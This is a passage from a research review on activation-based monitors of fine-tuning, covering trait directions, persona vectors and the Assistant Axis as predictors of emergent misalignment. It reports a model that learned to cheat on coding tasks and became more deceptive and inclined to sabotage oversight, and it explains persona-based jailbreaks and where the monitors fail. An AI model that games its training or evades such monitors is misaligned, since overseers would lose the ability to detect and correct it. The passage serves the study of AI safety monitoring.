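Models at the same position on this axis can be misaligned to different degrees. Two LLaMA runs ended at about 0.49, in units of the original activation's length. The one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time, and the one trained on subtly wrong advice did so 29.2 per cent of the time. Their positions on the seven separate directions differed, but this can't be seen from the single number.

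The direction of movement also did not reliably distinguish harmful from harmless training. In LLaMA and Gemma, training on harmless mathematics and on harmful medical advice moved activations in almost the same direction, each with a cosine similarity of about 0.98 to the main axis, but the medical training moved them further. In Mistral and Qwen, harmless training also differed somewhat in direction.

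Nghiem and colleagues therefore used random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the misalignment rate from all seven numbers. They fitted one forest per model and raised an alarm whenever the predicted rate exceeded 6 per cent. They tested the forests on 468 checkpoints from the three held-out datasets.

The forests missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints, a false negative rate of 1.8 per cent, and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones, a false positive rate of 2.0 per cent. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random dangerous checkpoint scores higher than a random safe one, was 0.989. AUROC depends only on how the checkpoints are ranked, so a monitor that predicted 2 per cent for every dangerous checkpoint and 1 per cent for every safe one would have an AUROC of 1 but would never raise an alarm at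 a threshold of 6 per cent.

The table compares the seven-trait monitor with several alternatives. The persona vector is a direction for evil, rebuilt with Chen and colleagues' method.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main axis only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
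| Seven principal components of the raw activation shifts | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Length of the average activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

The persona vector caught nearly every dangerous checkpoint but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Training loss did worst, presumably because it measures how well a model has learned its data, whether or not the data are harmful. Seven directions for unrelated properties, such as verbosity and humour, missed 36.9 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9 per cent. The seven traits' advantage therefore does not come just from having seven numbers.

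The comparison with the persona vector also depends on the prediction method. The persona result in the table comes from ridge regression, a linear method, which did best in calibration. With ridge regression, the seven traits missed 16.6 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1 per cent of safe ones, with an AUROC of 0.936. This was no better than the persona vector. With a random forest, the persona vector missed 14.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 8.4 per cent of safe ones. The seven-trait monitor did well because it combined the right directions with a method that could fit a curved relationship.

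Some single directions did much better than the main axis. When the experimenters removed traits one at a time, using only the calibration data to decide which to drop, honesty was the last one left. A forest that used only the honesty direction missed 6 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (2.8 per cent). A forest that used harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which all carry substantial weight on the main axis, missed 63, including every dangerous LLaMA checkpoint. So the direction in which models drift most is not necessarily the one that best distinguishes harmful training. Still, it would be risky to adopt honesty as the canonical direction, because the usefulness of each trait varied a great deal between models. In calibration, the best set of three traits was different for LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen, and no single trait appeared in all three sets.

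### Harmless training that also moves the model

All twelve harmless runs in the main test used the number sequences, which barely moved the models, so the test was easy for the monitor. A better test needs harmless training that causes substantial drift. Nghiem and colleagues built one from a dataset of stories that endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. They had GPT-4o write a safety-conscious story for each prompt to replace the reckless one. They then trained every model on 1,000 reckless stories and, separately, on the safe stories for the same prompts.

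The reckless stories produced misalignment rates of 7.4 to 26.4 per cent, depending on the model, compared with 0 to 0.5 per cent for the safe ones. Yet the safe stories moved LLaMA 72 per cent as far as the reckless ones did, and Qwen 65 per cent as far. Over all 312 checkpoints, without any refitting, the monitor still missed only 6.2 per cent of the dangerous ones and flagged only 0.9 per cent of the safe ones. In Qwen, however, it missed four of the eight dangerous checkpoints, possibly in part because their misalignment rates were close to the threshold.

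A monitor's calibration data also has to include enough dangerous examples. Subtly wrong professional advice, some of it medical, is fairly similar to the bad medical advice in the calibration data. When the experimenters left the medical advice out and tested on it, the monitor missed 85 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints in LLaMA and all of them in Qwen and Gemma. When they removed all three advice datasets from calibration, the monitor missed 68 per cent of dangerous advice checkpoints, but adding the extreme sports stories reduced that to 7.6 per cent. Without those stories, the calibration data contained no dangerous Qwen or Gemma checkpoints, so the forests for those models were trained without any examples of high misalignment rates.

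The models moved along the main axis for about 60 steps under LoRA but stopped within 10 under full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, so their position no longer showed how far the misalignment had progressed. The direction of movement was nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.91 between the two methods on the harmful datasets. When the experimenters applied the seven-trait monitor, calibrated on LoRA, to the fully fine-tuned models, it raised no false alarms but missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 34.8 per cent for a forest that used only the main axis. The seven-trait monitor still ranked the checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.931, but its predicted rates were too low. Lowering the alarm threshold to 3.5 per cent would have reduced the misses to 8.9 per cent, but the experimenters could find that threshold only because they already knew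 which checkpoints were dangerous.

### A preference learned from numbers

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data that seem unrelated to it. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied this in two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family. For example, they told one copy of a model, the teacher, that it loved cats and asked it to generate number sequences. They removed any sequences that visibly referred to cats, then fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student was given no instruction about cats, but it named them more often when asked about its favourite animal.

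The researchers represented the teacher's preference as a vector, the average shift in activations when a system prompt about cats replaced a neutral one. During training, they computed the cosine similarity between this vector and the student's shift from the original model. The similarity rose steadily over the first 1,000 steps.

As a control, the researchers trained another student on number sequences from a teacher with a neutral system prompt. The data format and training recipe were the same, but the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1, so general drift from training on numbers can't explain the rise. The teacher's vector is also a convincing canonical direction because the researchers could compute it before they trained the student.

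The shift appears to cause much of the new preference. Blank and colleagues reset the trained student's activations along the learned direction to their values in the original model and changed nothing else. This removed over half of the effect on behaviour. Part of the preference survived, so the student's average shift may not capture everything it learned. In another experiment, they removed the teacher's vector while it generated numbers, and students trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference.

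They propose that the system prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to imitate a steered model. The vector affects the numbers in ways specific to that model, so a student that starts from the same weights can lower its training loss by learning the vector, and it acquires the preference for cats as a result. If this is right, traits should transfer only when the vector can produce them by steering. Across 16 animals, steering success predicted transfer in Qwen, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering could not produce a preference for four animals, and none of those four preferences transferred.

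The student can also learn a vector without acquiring any recognisable trait. When Blank and colleagues steered the teacher with random vectors, students still learned to imitate the steering. High alignment with the teacher's vector therefore shows that the student has absorbed something from the teacher, but the student's behaviour changes only if the vector affects behaviour. Subliminal learning also depended on the training method, failing with plain stochastic gradient descent and under full fine-tuning.

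### The toxic persona feature

Researchers can look for a suitable direction among the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of choosing a trait in advance. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports such a search in GPT-4o. The researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's average activation on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning the model on incorrect advice. They then steered the original model with each of the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters.

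The increase in this feature separated every misaligned model in the researchers' main comparison from every aligned one. This result is less impressive because the researchers had used nine of those misaligned models to choose the feature.

They also trained separate models on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers, with 6,000 examples in each mixture. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was incorrect. In both subjects, the toxic persona feature had already risen substantially when only 5 per cent of the answers were incorrect and the misalignment score was still zero.

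Each point is a different finished model, not an earlier stage of the same training run, although the result is often taken as a case of early warning. The rise at 5 per cent shows that the feature is more sensitive than the behavioural test to a small amount of bad data, but not that a model trained for longer on the same mixture would eventually become misaligned. The sensitivity is still useful for checking a dataset, since the rise is a reason to look for incorrect answers before adding more data from the same source.

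### Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Activation shifts can also help find the training examples responsible for a behaviour. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate checkpoints. Its preference training used 378,341 pairs of answers to teach it to favour the answer a grader had preferred. The model almost never complied with harmful requests before this training, but afterwards it complied about 7 per cent of the time when the request ended with a harmless instruction, such as a word limit.

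The method computes two kinds of vector, both from the checkpoint before preference training. Writing ā for the activation averaged over the tokens of an answer,

behaviour vector = ā(new answer) − ā(old answer)

training vector = ā(preferred answer) − ā(rejected answer)

For the behaviour vector, the new answer is the one the model gives after preference training, and the old answer is the one it gave before. Xiao and Aranguri averaged the behaviour vectors from 150 prompts that triggered the harmful compliance. They then ranked all training pairs by the cosine similarity between their training vectors and this average. A pair with high similarity rewards a change in the text much like the one they want to explain.

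To test whether the top-ranked pairs caused the behaviour, they changed the data and repeated the preference training. They compared their ranking with a random one, a method based on the gradients of the training loss, and a language model that rated the toxicity of the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses on 120 test prompts. With the original data, 7.63 per cent of responses were harmful.

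| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 pairs removed | 30,000 pairs removed | Preference reversed in 30,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradients | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Toxicity ratings | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Activation shifts | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest by activation shift, about 8 per cent of the data, reduced harmful responses by nearly two thirds. Removing random pairs changed little, so the ranking identified pairs that contributed to the behaviour. Reversing the preference in the top-ranked pairs had an even larger effect. Reversing random pairs also lowered the rate of harmful responses, to 4.96 per cent, so some of that effect does not depend on the ranking.

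At 3,000 pairs, activation shifts did worse than both other methods. They seem better at finding a large group of contributing examples than the few most influential ones. But they cost about $30 for the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for toxicity ratings.

The study covers only one behaviour in one family of models, and the training data that caused the behaviour resembled it. In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, the preferred answer complied and the rejected one refused. Subliminal learning, in which a model can acquire a preference for cats from training on number sequences, would be a much harder test because the data look nothing like the behaviour.

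### Warnings and false alarms

An internal signal gives early warning if it crosses a preset threshold at a checkpoint before the behaviour becomes measurable. The crossing is a false alarm if the behaviour never follows. The seven-trait monitor seldom gave early warning. In the 24 held-out runs that became dangerous, its alarm came before the behaviour in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. On average, the alarm was 0.4 training steps early. All five of the monitor's false positives came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could also be called early warnings.

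Long training runs are much more likely to cause false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues trained the models for 626 steps on a harmless set of general instructions. None became dangerous, but an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69 per cent of the checkpoints. The researchers fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the alarm two more inputs, the number of steps and the average movement per step. The new alarm flagged every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice. It also flagged 2.8 per cent of the harmless checkpoints in Gemma and none in the other three models.

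Measuring drift from the starting point cannot reveal misalignment that the starting model already has, because that model's drift is zero by definition, however harmful it is. In runs that started from a misaligned model, the standard monitor never raised an alarm, and recalibrating it did not solve the problem.

When the signal rises but the behavioural test does not detect a change, the test may have missed something. OpenAI's researchers trained a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks. It scored 0 per cent on their main misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than before. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight. A rise in the signal should therefore be followed by broader behavioural testing before anyone dismisses it as a false alarm.

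The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common dangerous checkpoints are. They made up 46 per cent of the checkpoints in the main test of the seven-trait monitor. If only 100 out of 10,000 checkpoints were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, the monitor would flag about 98 of the dangerous checkpoints and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be false. The persona vector, with its false positive rate of 25.5 per cent, would raise about 26 false alarms for every correct one. The seven-trait monitor would still reduce the number of checkpoints that need a behavioural test from 10,000 to about 300.

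## Comparing projections with behaviour across conversations and traits

In a study of a training run, each data point is a checkpoint. Researchers also compare projections with behaviour across prompts, conversations, traits and finished models, and a correlation at one of these levels may not hold at another. For example, a projection might reliably identify the prompts on which a particular model gives harmful answers. This would help to screen that model's conversations, but it wouldn't show that a second model with a higher average projection is more harmful, because the second model might just have larger activations.

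### How pooling creates a correlation

Suppose researchers record eight conversations with one model, four about programming and four in which it plays a fictional character. For each conversation, they measure the model's projection on a direction they call "harmfulness", then ask the same set of questions and count the harmful answers.

| Conversations | Projections | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
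| Programming | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 0, 10, 0, 10 |
| Role-play | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 20, 30, 20, 30 |

In the programming conversations, the harm rate averages 5 per cent at a projection of 1 and 5 per cent at a projection of 3, so the correlation is zero. It is also zero in the role-play conversations, where the harm rate averages 25 per cent at both positions. For all eight conversations together, the products of the deviations from the two averages add up to 160, and the squared deviations add up to 40 and 1,000. The correlation is

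r = 160 / √(40 × 1,000) = 0.8

The correlation between the projection and the harm rate comes entirely from the difference between conversations with and without role-play. Role-play raises both, so a direction for fictional language would correlate with the harm rate just as strongly as a direction for harm. Researchers can check for this by computing the correlation separately in each group.

Pooling data from different models can also reverse a correlation. Suppose one model has projections of 4 and 6 with harm rates of 0 and 10 per cent, and another has projections of 0 and 2 with harm rates of 20 and 30 per cent. The correlation is 1 within each model but −0.6 across all four points.

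### The Assistant Axis

*The Assistant Axis*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, Oxford and the MATS training programme, compares projections with behaviour across conversations. The projections are onto a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its usual character as a helpful assistant.

The researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4 to list 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and write five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role from each model. A judge model sorted the responses into full role-play, partial role-play (in which the model still identifies as an AI) and no role-play. The researchers discarded the last group, then averaged the middle-layer activations over the response tokens in each remaining group that had at least ten responses. Each role therefore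 produced up to two vectors, for a total of 377 to 463 per model.

They then ran a principal component analysis on these vectors. The first component, the direction along which the roles differ most, had fantastical characters such as the bard and the ghost at one end and the evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The roles' positions along this component were very similar in all three models, with pairwise correlations above 0.92.

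To locate the ordinary assistant, the researchers collected another 1,200 answers to the same questions, either with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself". On each component, the two most extreme roles marked 0 and 1. The average of these answers was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

The Assistant Axis itself is a difference in means:

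a = μ(ordinary answers) − μ(full role-play)

In every model, the difference in means had a cosine similarity with the first principal component above 0.71 at the middle layer and above 0.60 at all layers. The principal component analysis used only the role vectors, so the method did not guarantee this agreement. Still, a cosine of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45°, so the two directions are not interchangeable in principle. The researchers recommend the difference in means for other models because their first component might represent something else.

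Like other directions from system prompts, the axis also includes differences in style, such as that between a bard's answers and an assistant's.

### Drift during conversations

The researchers simulated conversations of up to 15 turns to see whether models leave the assistant role without being told to. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user, and the target models received no system prompt. The researchers ran 100 conversations in each of four areas: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. All three targets stayed close to their usual position in the coding and writing conversations. They drifted a long way towards the role-play end in the therapy and philosophy conversations, whichever model played the user.

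The researchers next measured how well a user's message predicts the position of the reply. For each target, they converted about 15,000 messages into embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text, and fitted a linear regression. The latest message alone accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variance in the model's position, as measured by R². Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, requests for a particular authorial voice and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away.

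The regression combined all four areas, so some of this fit may come from differences between them. Messages about code and messages about grief are easy to tell apart by their embeddings, and the average position on the axis also differed between those areas. Even so, the result suggests that a reading on the axis depends heavily on the user's latest request. A low reading may mean only that the user asked for a poem in an unusual voice.

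The same messages were much worse at predicting the change from the model's previous position, with an R² of 0.10. The researchers conclude that the position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before. But the change also depends on the previous message, which the regression left out, so the low R² is weak evidence about the influence of earlier turns.

### What the correlation with harm measures

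In the comparison with harmful behaviour, each data point is the first turn of a conversation. The model received one of the 275 role prompts and one of ten unrelated questions, which gave 2,750 first turns per model. The researchers measured the projection of each first answer. They then continued each conversation separately with each of 440 harmful questions and computed the percentage of second answers that were harmful. First answers further from the assistant end tended to be followed by a higher percentage of harmful answers, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

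Squaring these figures gives 0.15 to 0.27, so a straight-line prediction from the projection would account for 15 to 27 per cent of the variance in the harm rate between first turns.

The role prompt comes before both the measurement and the harmful question, and it is still part of the conversation when the model answers. A prompt to play a criminal can move the activations and encourage harmful answers through separate routes. The result may therefore not be a forecast from the model's internal state, even though the measurement comes before the harmful question. A researcher who knew only the role's name might predict the harm rate as well or better.

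The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the assistant along the axis, but the demon gives harmful answers more often. The axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character and gives little information about the character that replaces it.

The relation is also one-sided. First answers near the assistant end very rarely led to harmful ones, while answers far from it led to harm in some roles but not others. A single correlation coefficient describes this pattern poorly. The harm rate on each side of a threshold would be more useful for screening conversations, because further checks could be limited to those with readings far from the assistant end.

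The 2,750 points are not independent either, since each role supplies ten. A correlation of this size would be very unlikely to arise by chance even among 275 roles, but its exact value depends on which roles are on the list. Adding more benevolent fantastical characters would probably lower it. Within each model, all the points come from the same weights, so the correlation doesn't show whether fine-tuning that moves a model along the axis also makes it more harmful.

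### Steering and capping

The researchers also changed the position directly by adding the axis to the activations, in the direction away from the assistant. They tested this on 50 roles that the models usually play while still identifying as an AI, such as lawyer and debugger. The models became more likely to adopt the role completely. When told to be a debugger, Qwen normally gave its own name, but when steered it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma shifted into mystical, poetic prose.

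Persona-based jailbreaks ask a model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. Without steering, these jailbreaks produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for the same questions on their own. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced the rate of harmful answers to the jailbreaks, mostly because the models gave harmless answers rather than because they refused. Steering away from the assistant increased the rate slightly.

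These results support the claim that the axis affects how readily a model adopts a character. They don't show that the axis represents harm specifically, because the jailbreaks work by getting the model to adopt a harmful character, so anything that weakened role-play would reduce their success.

Part of what the axis represents seems to exist before assistant training. When the researchers applied the axes from two finished models to the corresponding base models, which had no such training, the base models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals.

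Constant steering changes every activation, including those already in the normal range. The researchers therefore developed activation capping, which changes an activation only when its projection falls below a threshold τ. With v as the axis scaled to length 1, the rule is

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 5 and the projection is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

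They set τ at roughly the average for ordinary assistant answers and applied the rule in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. They compared many thresholds and ranges of layers on these same evaluations and reported the best, so the benefit on new prompts could be somewhat smaller.

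They also replayed several conversations in which a model had drifted. In one, Llama had eventually endorsed a distressed simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the signs of serious distress and encouraged the user to seek support from other people. These are individual cases with simulated or researcher-written users, so they work better as illustrations than as measurements.

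Another conversation shows that a normal projection does not guarantee normal behaviour. After a jailbreak prompt, Qwen played a broker of insider information, and its projection fell as it answered unethical requests. Several ordinary questions about investing brought the projection back into the assistant range. When the user then asked about obtaining a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated attempts.

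### Predicting how values generalise

A comparison can also use pairs of traits as its data points. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the similarity of two values in a model's activations predicts how training on one affects the other.

They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and respecting users' autonomy. They trained four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family, on one value at a time, using two methods. Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to imitate 5,000 example answers that followed the value. Direct preference optimisation taught it to favour the answer that followed the value better in each of 4,000 pairs. Only 49 values had enough suitable pairs, so the main comparison used those 49 for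 training and all 66 for testing.

The tests were 11,188 situations in which two values recommended different actions. A language model scored how closely each trained model's response followed each value, and the researchers averaged the scores for a value into a number between 0 and 1. If training on value A changes the score for value B from s to s′, the effect is

G(A, B) = (s′ − s) / (1 − s) if the score rises

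G(A, B) = (s′ − s) / s if it falls

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the distance to perfect adherence, so the effect is 0.5. A fall from 0.6 to 0.3 gives an effect of −0.5. In Qwen-3-8B, preference training on one value had substantial side effects on others. The effect on the trained value averaged 0.33, and the effect on other values averaged 0.18 in magnitude.

Liu and colleagues compared five ways of predicting the effects from the original model. Each represents a value as a vector and uses the cosine similarity between two vectors as the prediction.

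1. Description embeddings represent the written definition of the value.
2. Behaviour embeddings represent the difference between the texts of answers that follow the value and answers that oppose it.
3. Weight vectors are the difference between the weights of two models, one fine-tuned on each kind of answer.
4. Persona vectors are the difference in average activations between the two kinds of answer.
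5. Gradient vectors estimate how preference training would change the activations.

The score for each method was the Spearman correlation between its predictions and the measured effects. This compares only the order of the two sets of numbers, so their relation need not be linear. Averaged over the models and training methods, the description embeddings reached only 0.05, hardly better than chance. The best activation-based results reached 0.45, with persona and gradient vectors ahead of the other methods. Behaviour embeddings did significantly worse than the activation-based methods but much better than descriptions, so even without access to the model's activations, examples of a value in use are more informative than its definition.

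No method based on cosine similarity could score 1, because cosine similarity gives the same value for two traits in either order. If training on honesty increases tact more than training on tact increases honesty, one value cannot match both effects. Liu and colleagues estimate that a symmetric prediction could score at most 0.89, so a score of 0.45 still leaves a lot unexplained.

Results from another trained model are a stricter comparison. Across the eight combinations of model and training method, the measured effects correlated with one another at 0.76 on average. The *May research note*, an earlier report on the project, gives correlations of about 0.32 for persona vectors and 0.63 for another trained model in a similar comparison. Activations are a much weaker guide than a previous training experiment, but using them takes far less compute, since the experiment requires a separate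 fine-tuned model for every value.

Pooling may also account for some of the 0.45 correlation. When Liu and colleagues grouped a different set of 266 values by their persona vectors, they found four broad clusters, including one for careful reasoning and another for supportive relationships with users. If training on any careful-reasoning value improved all the others in its cluster equally, similarity would predict differences in effect between clusters but not within them. Computing the correlation within each cluster would show whether similarity also predicts differences among related values.

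Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 different sets of six values, producing a separate model for each set. They measured each set's coherence, the average cosine similarity between its persona vectors. They then inserted an answer that violated the values into the conversation and checked whether the model returned to those values. Models trained on more coherent sets did so more often, with a correlation of 0.43. When coherence was computed from descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant. However, a coherent set also gives the model more practice at whatever its six values have in common, which may be why the training was more robust.

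*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026), which introduced the gradient method, also reports a generally positive correlation between predicted and actual changes in values during training, but warns that confounders can affect such predictions.

Liu and colleagues extracted persona vectors from base models under opposed system prompts, and these vectors partly predicted the effects of training. This is some of the better evidence that directions from prompts contain information about trained behaviour. But the similarity between two directions helps predict which values change together, and doesn't measure how strongly a particular trained model holds either value.

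### Persona scores for system prompts

*Neural Transparency* used persona vectors to predict a chatbot's character before the chatbot wrote anything. The paper's persona score is the projection of the activation at the last token of the system prompt onto the persona vector, divided by the vector's length.

To test the scores, the researchers had Claude Haiku 3.5 write system prompts that requested a trait at a level from 1 to 5, with five prompts per level. For each of eight traits, they fitted a straight line relating the requested level to the score. R² was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity. It was 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination, the tendency to state falsehoods as fact.

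The ranking makes sense. A prompt that asks for a formal chatbot probably contains formal or informal wording that the model can represent directly, while a prompt that requests hallucination has no obvious equivalent. This is unfortunate for safety, because hallucination and sycophancy matter more than formality.

The regressions also compare the scores with what a prompt requested, not with how the chatbot behaved. A model could represent "be extremely empathetic" perfectly and still write cold answers. Claude Haiku 3.5 wrote the prompts for both extracting and testing the directions, which may have made the task easier. The researchers picked the layer with the highest average R² on the same 25 test prompts per trait, so the figures are probably somewhat too high. They also noticed that shorter prompts gave scores of larger magnitude even when the content was equivalent.

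A study with 80 participants had this problem. Participants wrote a system prompt for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted the chatbot's traits. Their predictions differed significantly from the persona scores on 11 of the 15 trait expressions the researchers could analyse. For instance, participants predicted more honesty and less sycophancy than the scores indicated. The researchers treated the scores as the chatbot's actual traits and concluded that the participants were miscalibrated. Without an independent rating of the chatbot's answers, some of the error could equally be in the scores.

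### Why prompted traits are an easier case

A persona vector comes from a model that is following an instruction, so part of the vector may represent the instruction rather than the trait. That part helps to track prompted behaviour, but it will not help to track traits that a model acquired through training.

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, estimated how much of a prompted direction is of this kind. They studied ten basic human values, such as achievement and conformity, in two Qwen models and one Llama model. The models answered questions from a set of 26,334 real user queries, once with no system prompt and once with a system prompt instructing them to hold a particular value. In each condition, they took the difference in mean activation between answers that expressed the value and answers that did not, which gave an "intrinsic" vector from the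 unprompted answers and a "prompted" vector from the prompted ones.

The two vectors had a positive cosine similarity at every layer but were clearly different. To isolate what was specific to the prompted one, Han and colleagues removed its component along the intrinsic one:

v(prompted only) = v(prompted) − (v(prompted) · û) û

where û is the intrinsic vector scaled to length 1. They did the same in reverse, then steered the models with all four vectors. The table gives the average increase in the target value for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across questions in five languages.

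| Steering vector | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.98 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.04 |
| Intrinsic only | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Prompted only | 1.62 | 0.52 |

After Han and colleagues removed everything the prompted vector shared with the intrinsic one, it kept most of its effect on the questionnaire but only half of its effect in free-form answers. They found that the prompted-only part mainly strengthens instruction following, even on unrelated tasks such as jailbreaking. Steering with it also produced repetitive text full of words that name the value, such as "achieve", "excellence" and "goal" for achievement.

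This evidence is indirect, because the intrinsic vectors come from the default values of finished models, which may differ from a newly trained trait. Still, the effect on measurement could be large. Suppose the first entry of an activation represents a value and the second represents compliance with an instruction. A system prompt moves the activation by (4, 3), which gives a direction of (0.8, 0.6) and a projection of 5. Training that instils the same value to the same degree moves the activation by (4, 0), which gives a projection of only 3.2. Training that only makes the model follow instructions more closely might move the activation by (0, 3), which gives a projection of 1.8 even though the value has not changed.

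System prompts also produce more extreme differences than most training does. A set of prompts can have a model play characters ranging from a saint to a villain, while ten versions of a commercial assistant may all be fairly polite. Even if the direction has the same relation to behaviour in both cases, the correlation will usually be lower among the ten assistants, because the differences between them are smaller relative to the measurement noise.

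## Ruling out surface features

A projection can correlate with harmful behaviour because the harmful examples were shorter, formatted differently or about a different topic. Researchers can test for this in several ways, but each removes only certain kinds of difference and can also remove part of the disposition.

### What a difference in means contains

To see how a surface feature gets into a direction, write the activation for example i as

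hᵢ = m + dᵢu + sᵢw + eᵢ

Here m is a vector common to all examples, dᵢ is the degree to which the example shows the disposition, and u is the unit direction that represents the disposition. Similarly, sᵢ is the amount of some style feature, such as brevity, and w is its direction. The last term, eᵢ, is noise that averages out to zero over many examples. Averaging over each set and subtracting gives

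v = (d̄⁺ − d̄⁻)u + (s̄⁺ − s̄⁻)w + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

The common vector m cancels, but the style term remains whenever the two sets differ in average style. The style term has the same form as the disposition term, so v alone is not enough to tell the two terms apart.

More data reduces only the noise. If the noise in each entry has standard deviation σ and each set has n examples, the noise left in each entry of v has standard deviation σ√(2/n), which is 0.2σ for 50 examples per set and 0.02σ for 5,000. The style term doesn't depend on n, so a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture.

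Many small style differences can also add up. Suppose the disposition differs by 3 between the sets, twenty style features each differ by 1, and all the directions are at right angles to each other. The cosine similarity between v and u is then 3 / √(9 + 20) = 0.56, even though no single style feature contributes much.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, measured how much prompt wording determines a model's direction for evaluation awareness, its ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then put the same task text into each. This gave 36 directions in each of ten models. Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while two from different pairs of wordings had a cosine similarity of 0.37.

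The wording even affected conclusions about model size. Noël scored each direction by how well it separated test prompts from ordinary ones in four sizes of Qwen2.5. With the test wording fixed, changing the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between score and model size from 0.94 to −0.82. A correlation across four models is imprecise, but positive and negative correlations also appeared in the two other model families Noël checked.

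If style and disposition always occur together, no analysis of the examples can separate them. When sᵢ = kdᵢ for every example, the activation is m + dᵢ(u + kw) + eᵢ, and u + kw behaves like a single direction. Researchers then need new examples that have the style without the disposition, or the disposition without the style.

### Twenty-four traits and a shared drift

Fine-tune directions have a similar problem. The average shift of a model trained on trait k is roughly

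fₖ = c + tₖ

where c is the drift common to all the training runs and tₖ is specific to the trait.

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, estimated how large the common part is. They fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, such as self-preservation or a mixture of honesty and humility. They ran 50 neutral prompts through every copy and the original model, and computed each copy's average shift in activations at layer 31. All 276 pairs of the resulting directions had positive cosine similarity, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84.

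A single shared axis accounted for about 52 per cent of each direction's length, which is enough to hide a fair amount of opposition between traits. The axis alone adds 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.27 to the cosine similarity between two directions. The parts left after removing the axis contribute 0.73 times the cosine between them, so even if that cosine were −0.3, the total similarity would be 0.05.

Hunter and colleagues therefore removed the shared axis and compared the remainders. A factor analysis of the models' behaviour, which groups traits that tend to rise and fall together, had identified traits that should be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources. The remainders for these traits were no more opposed than those for random pairs (p = 0.68). Random pairs are the right comparison because subtracting an average makes the remainders sum to zero, which gives slightly negative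 cosines whatever the directions represent. Of the six behavioural factors, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than expected by chance. The results were consistent at layers 18 and 27.

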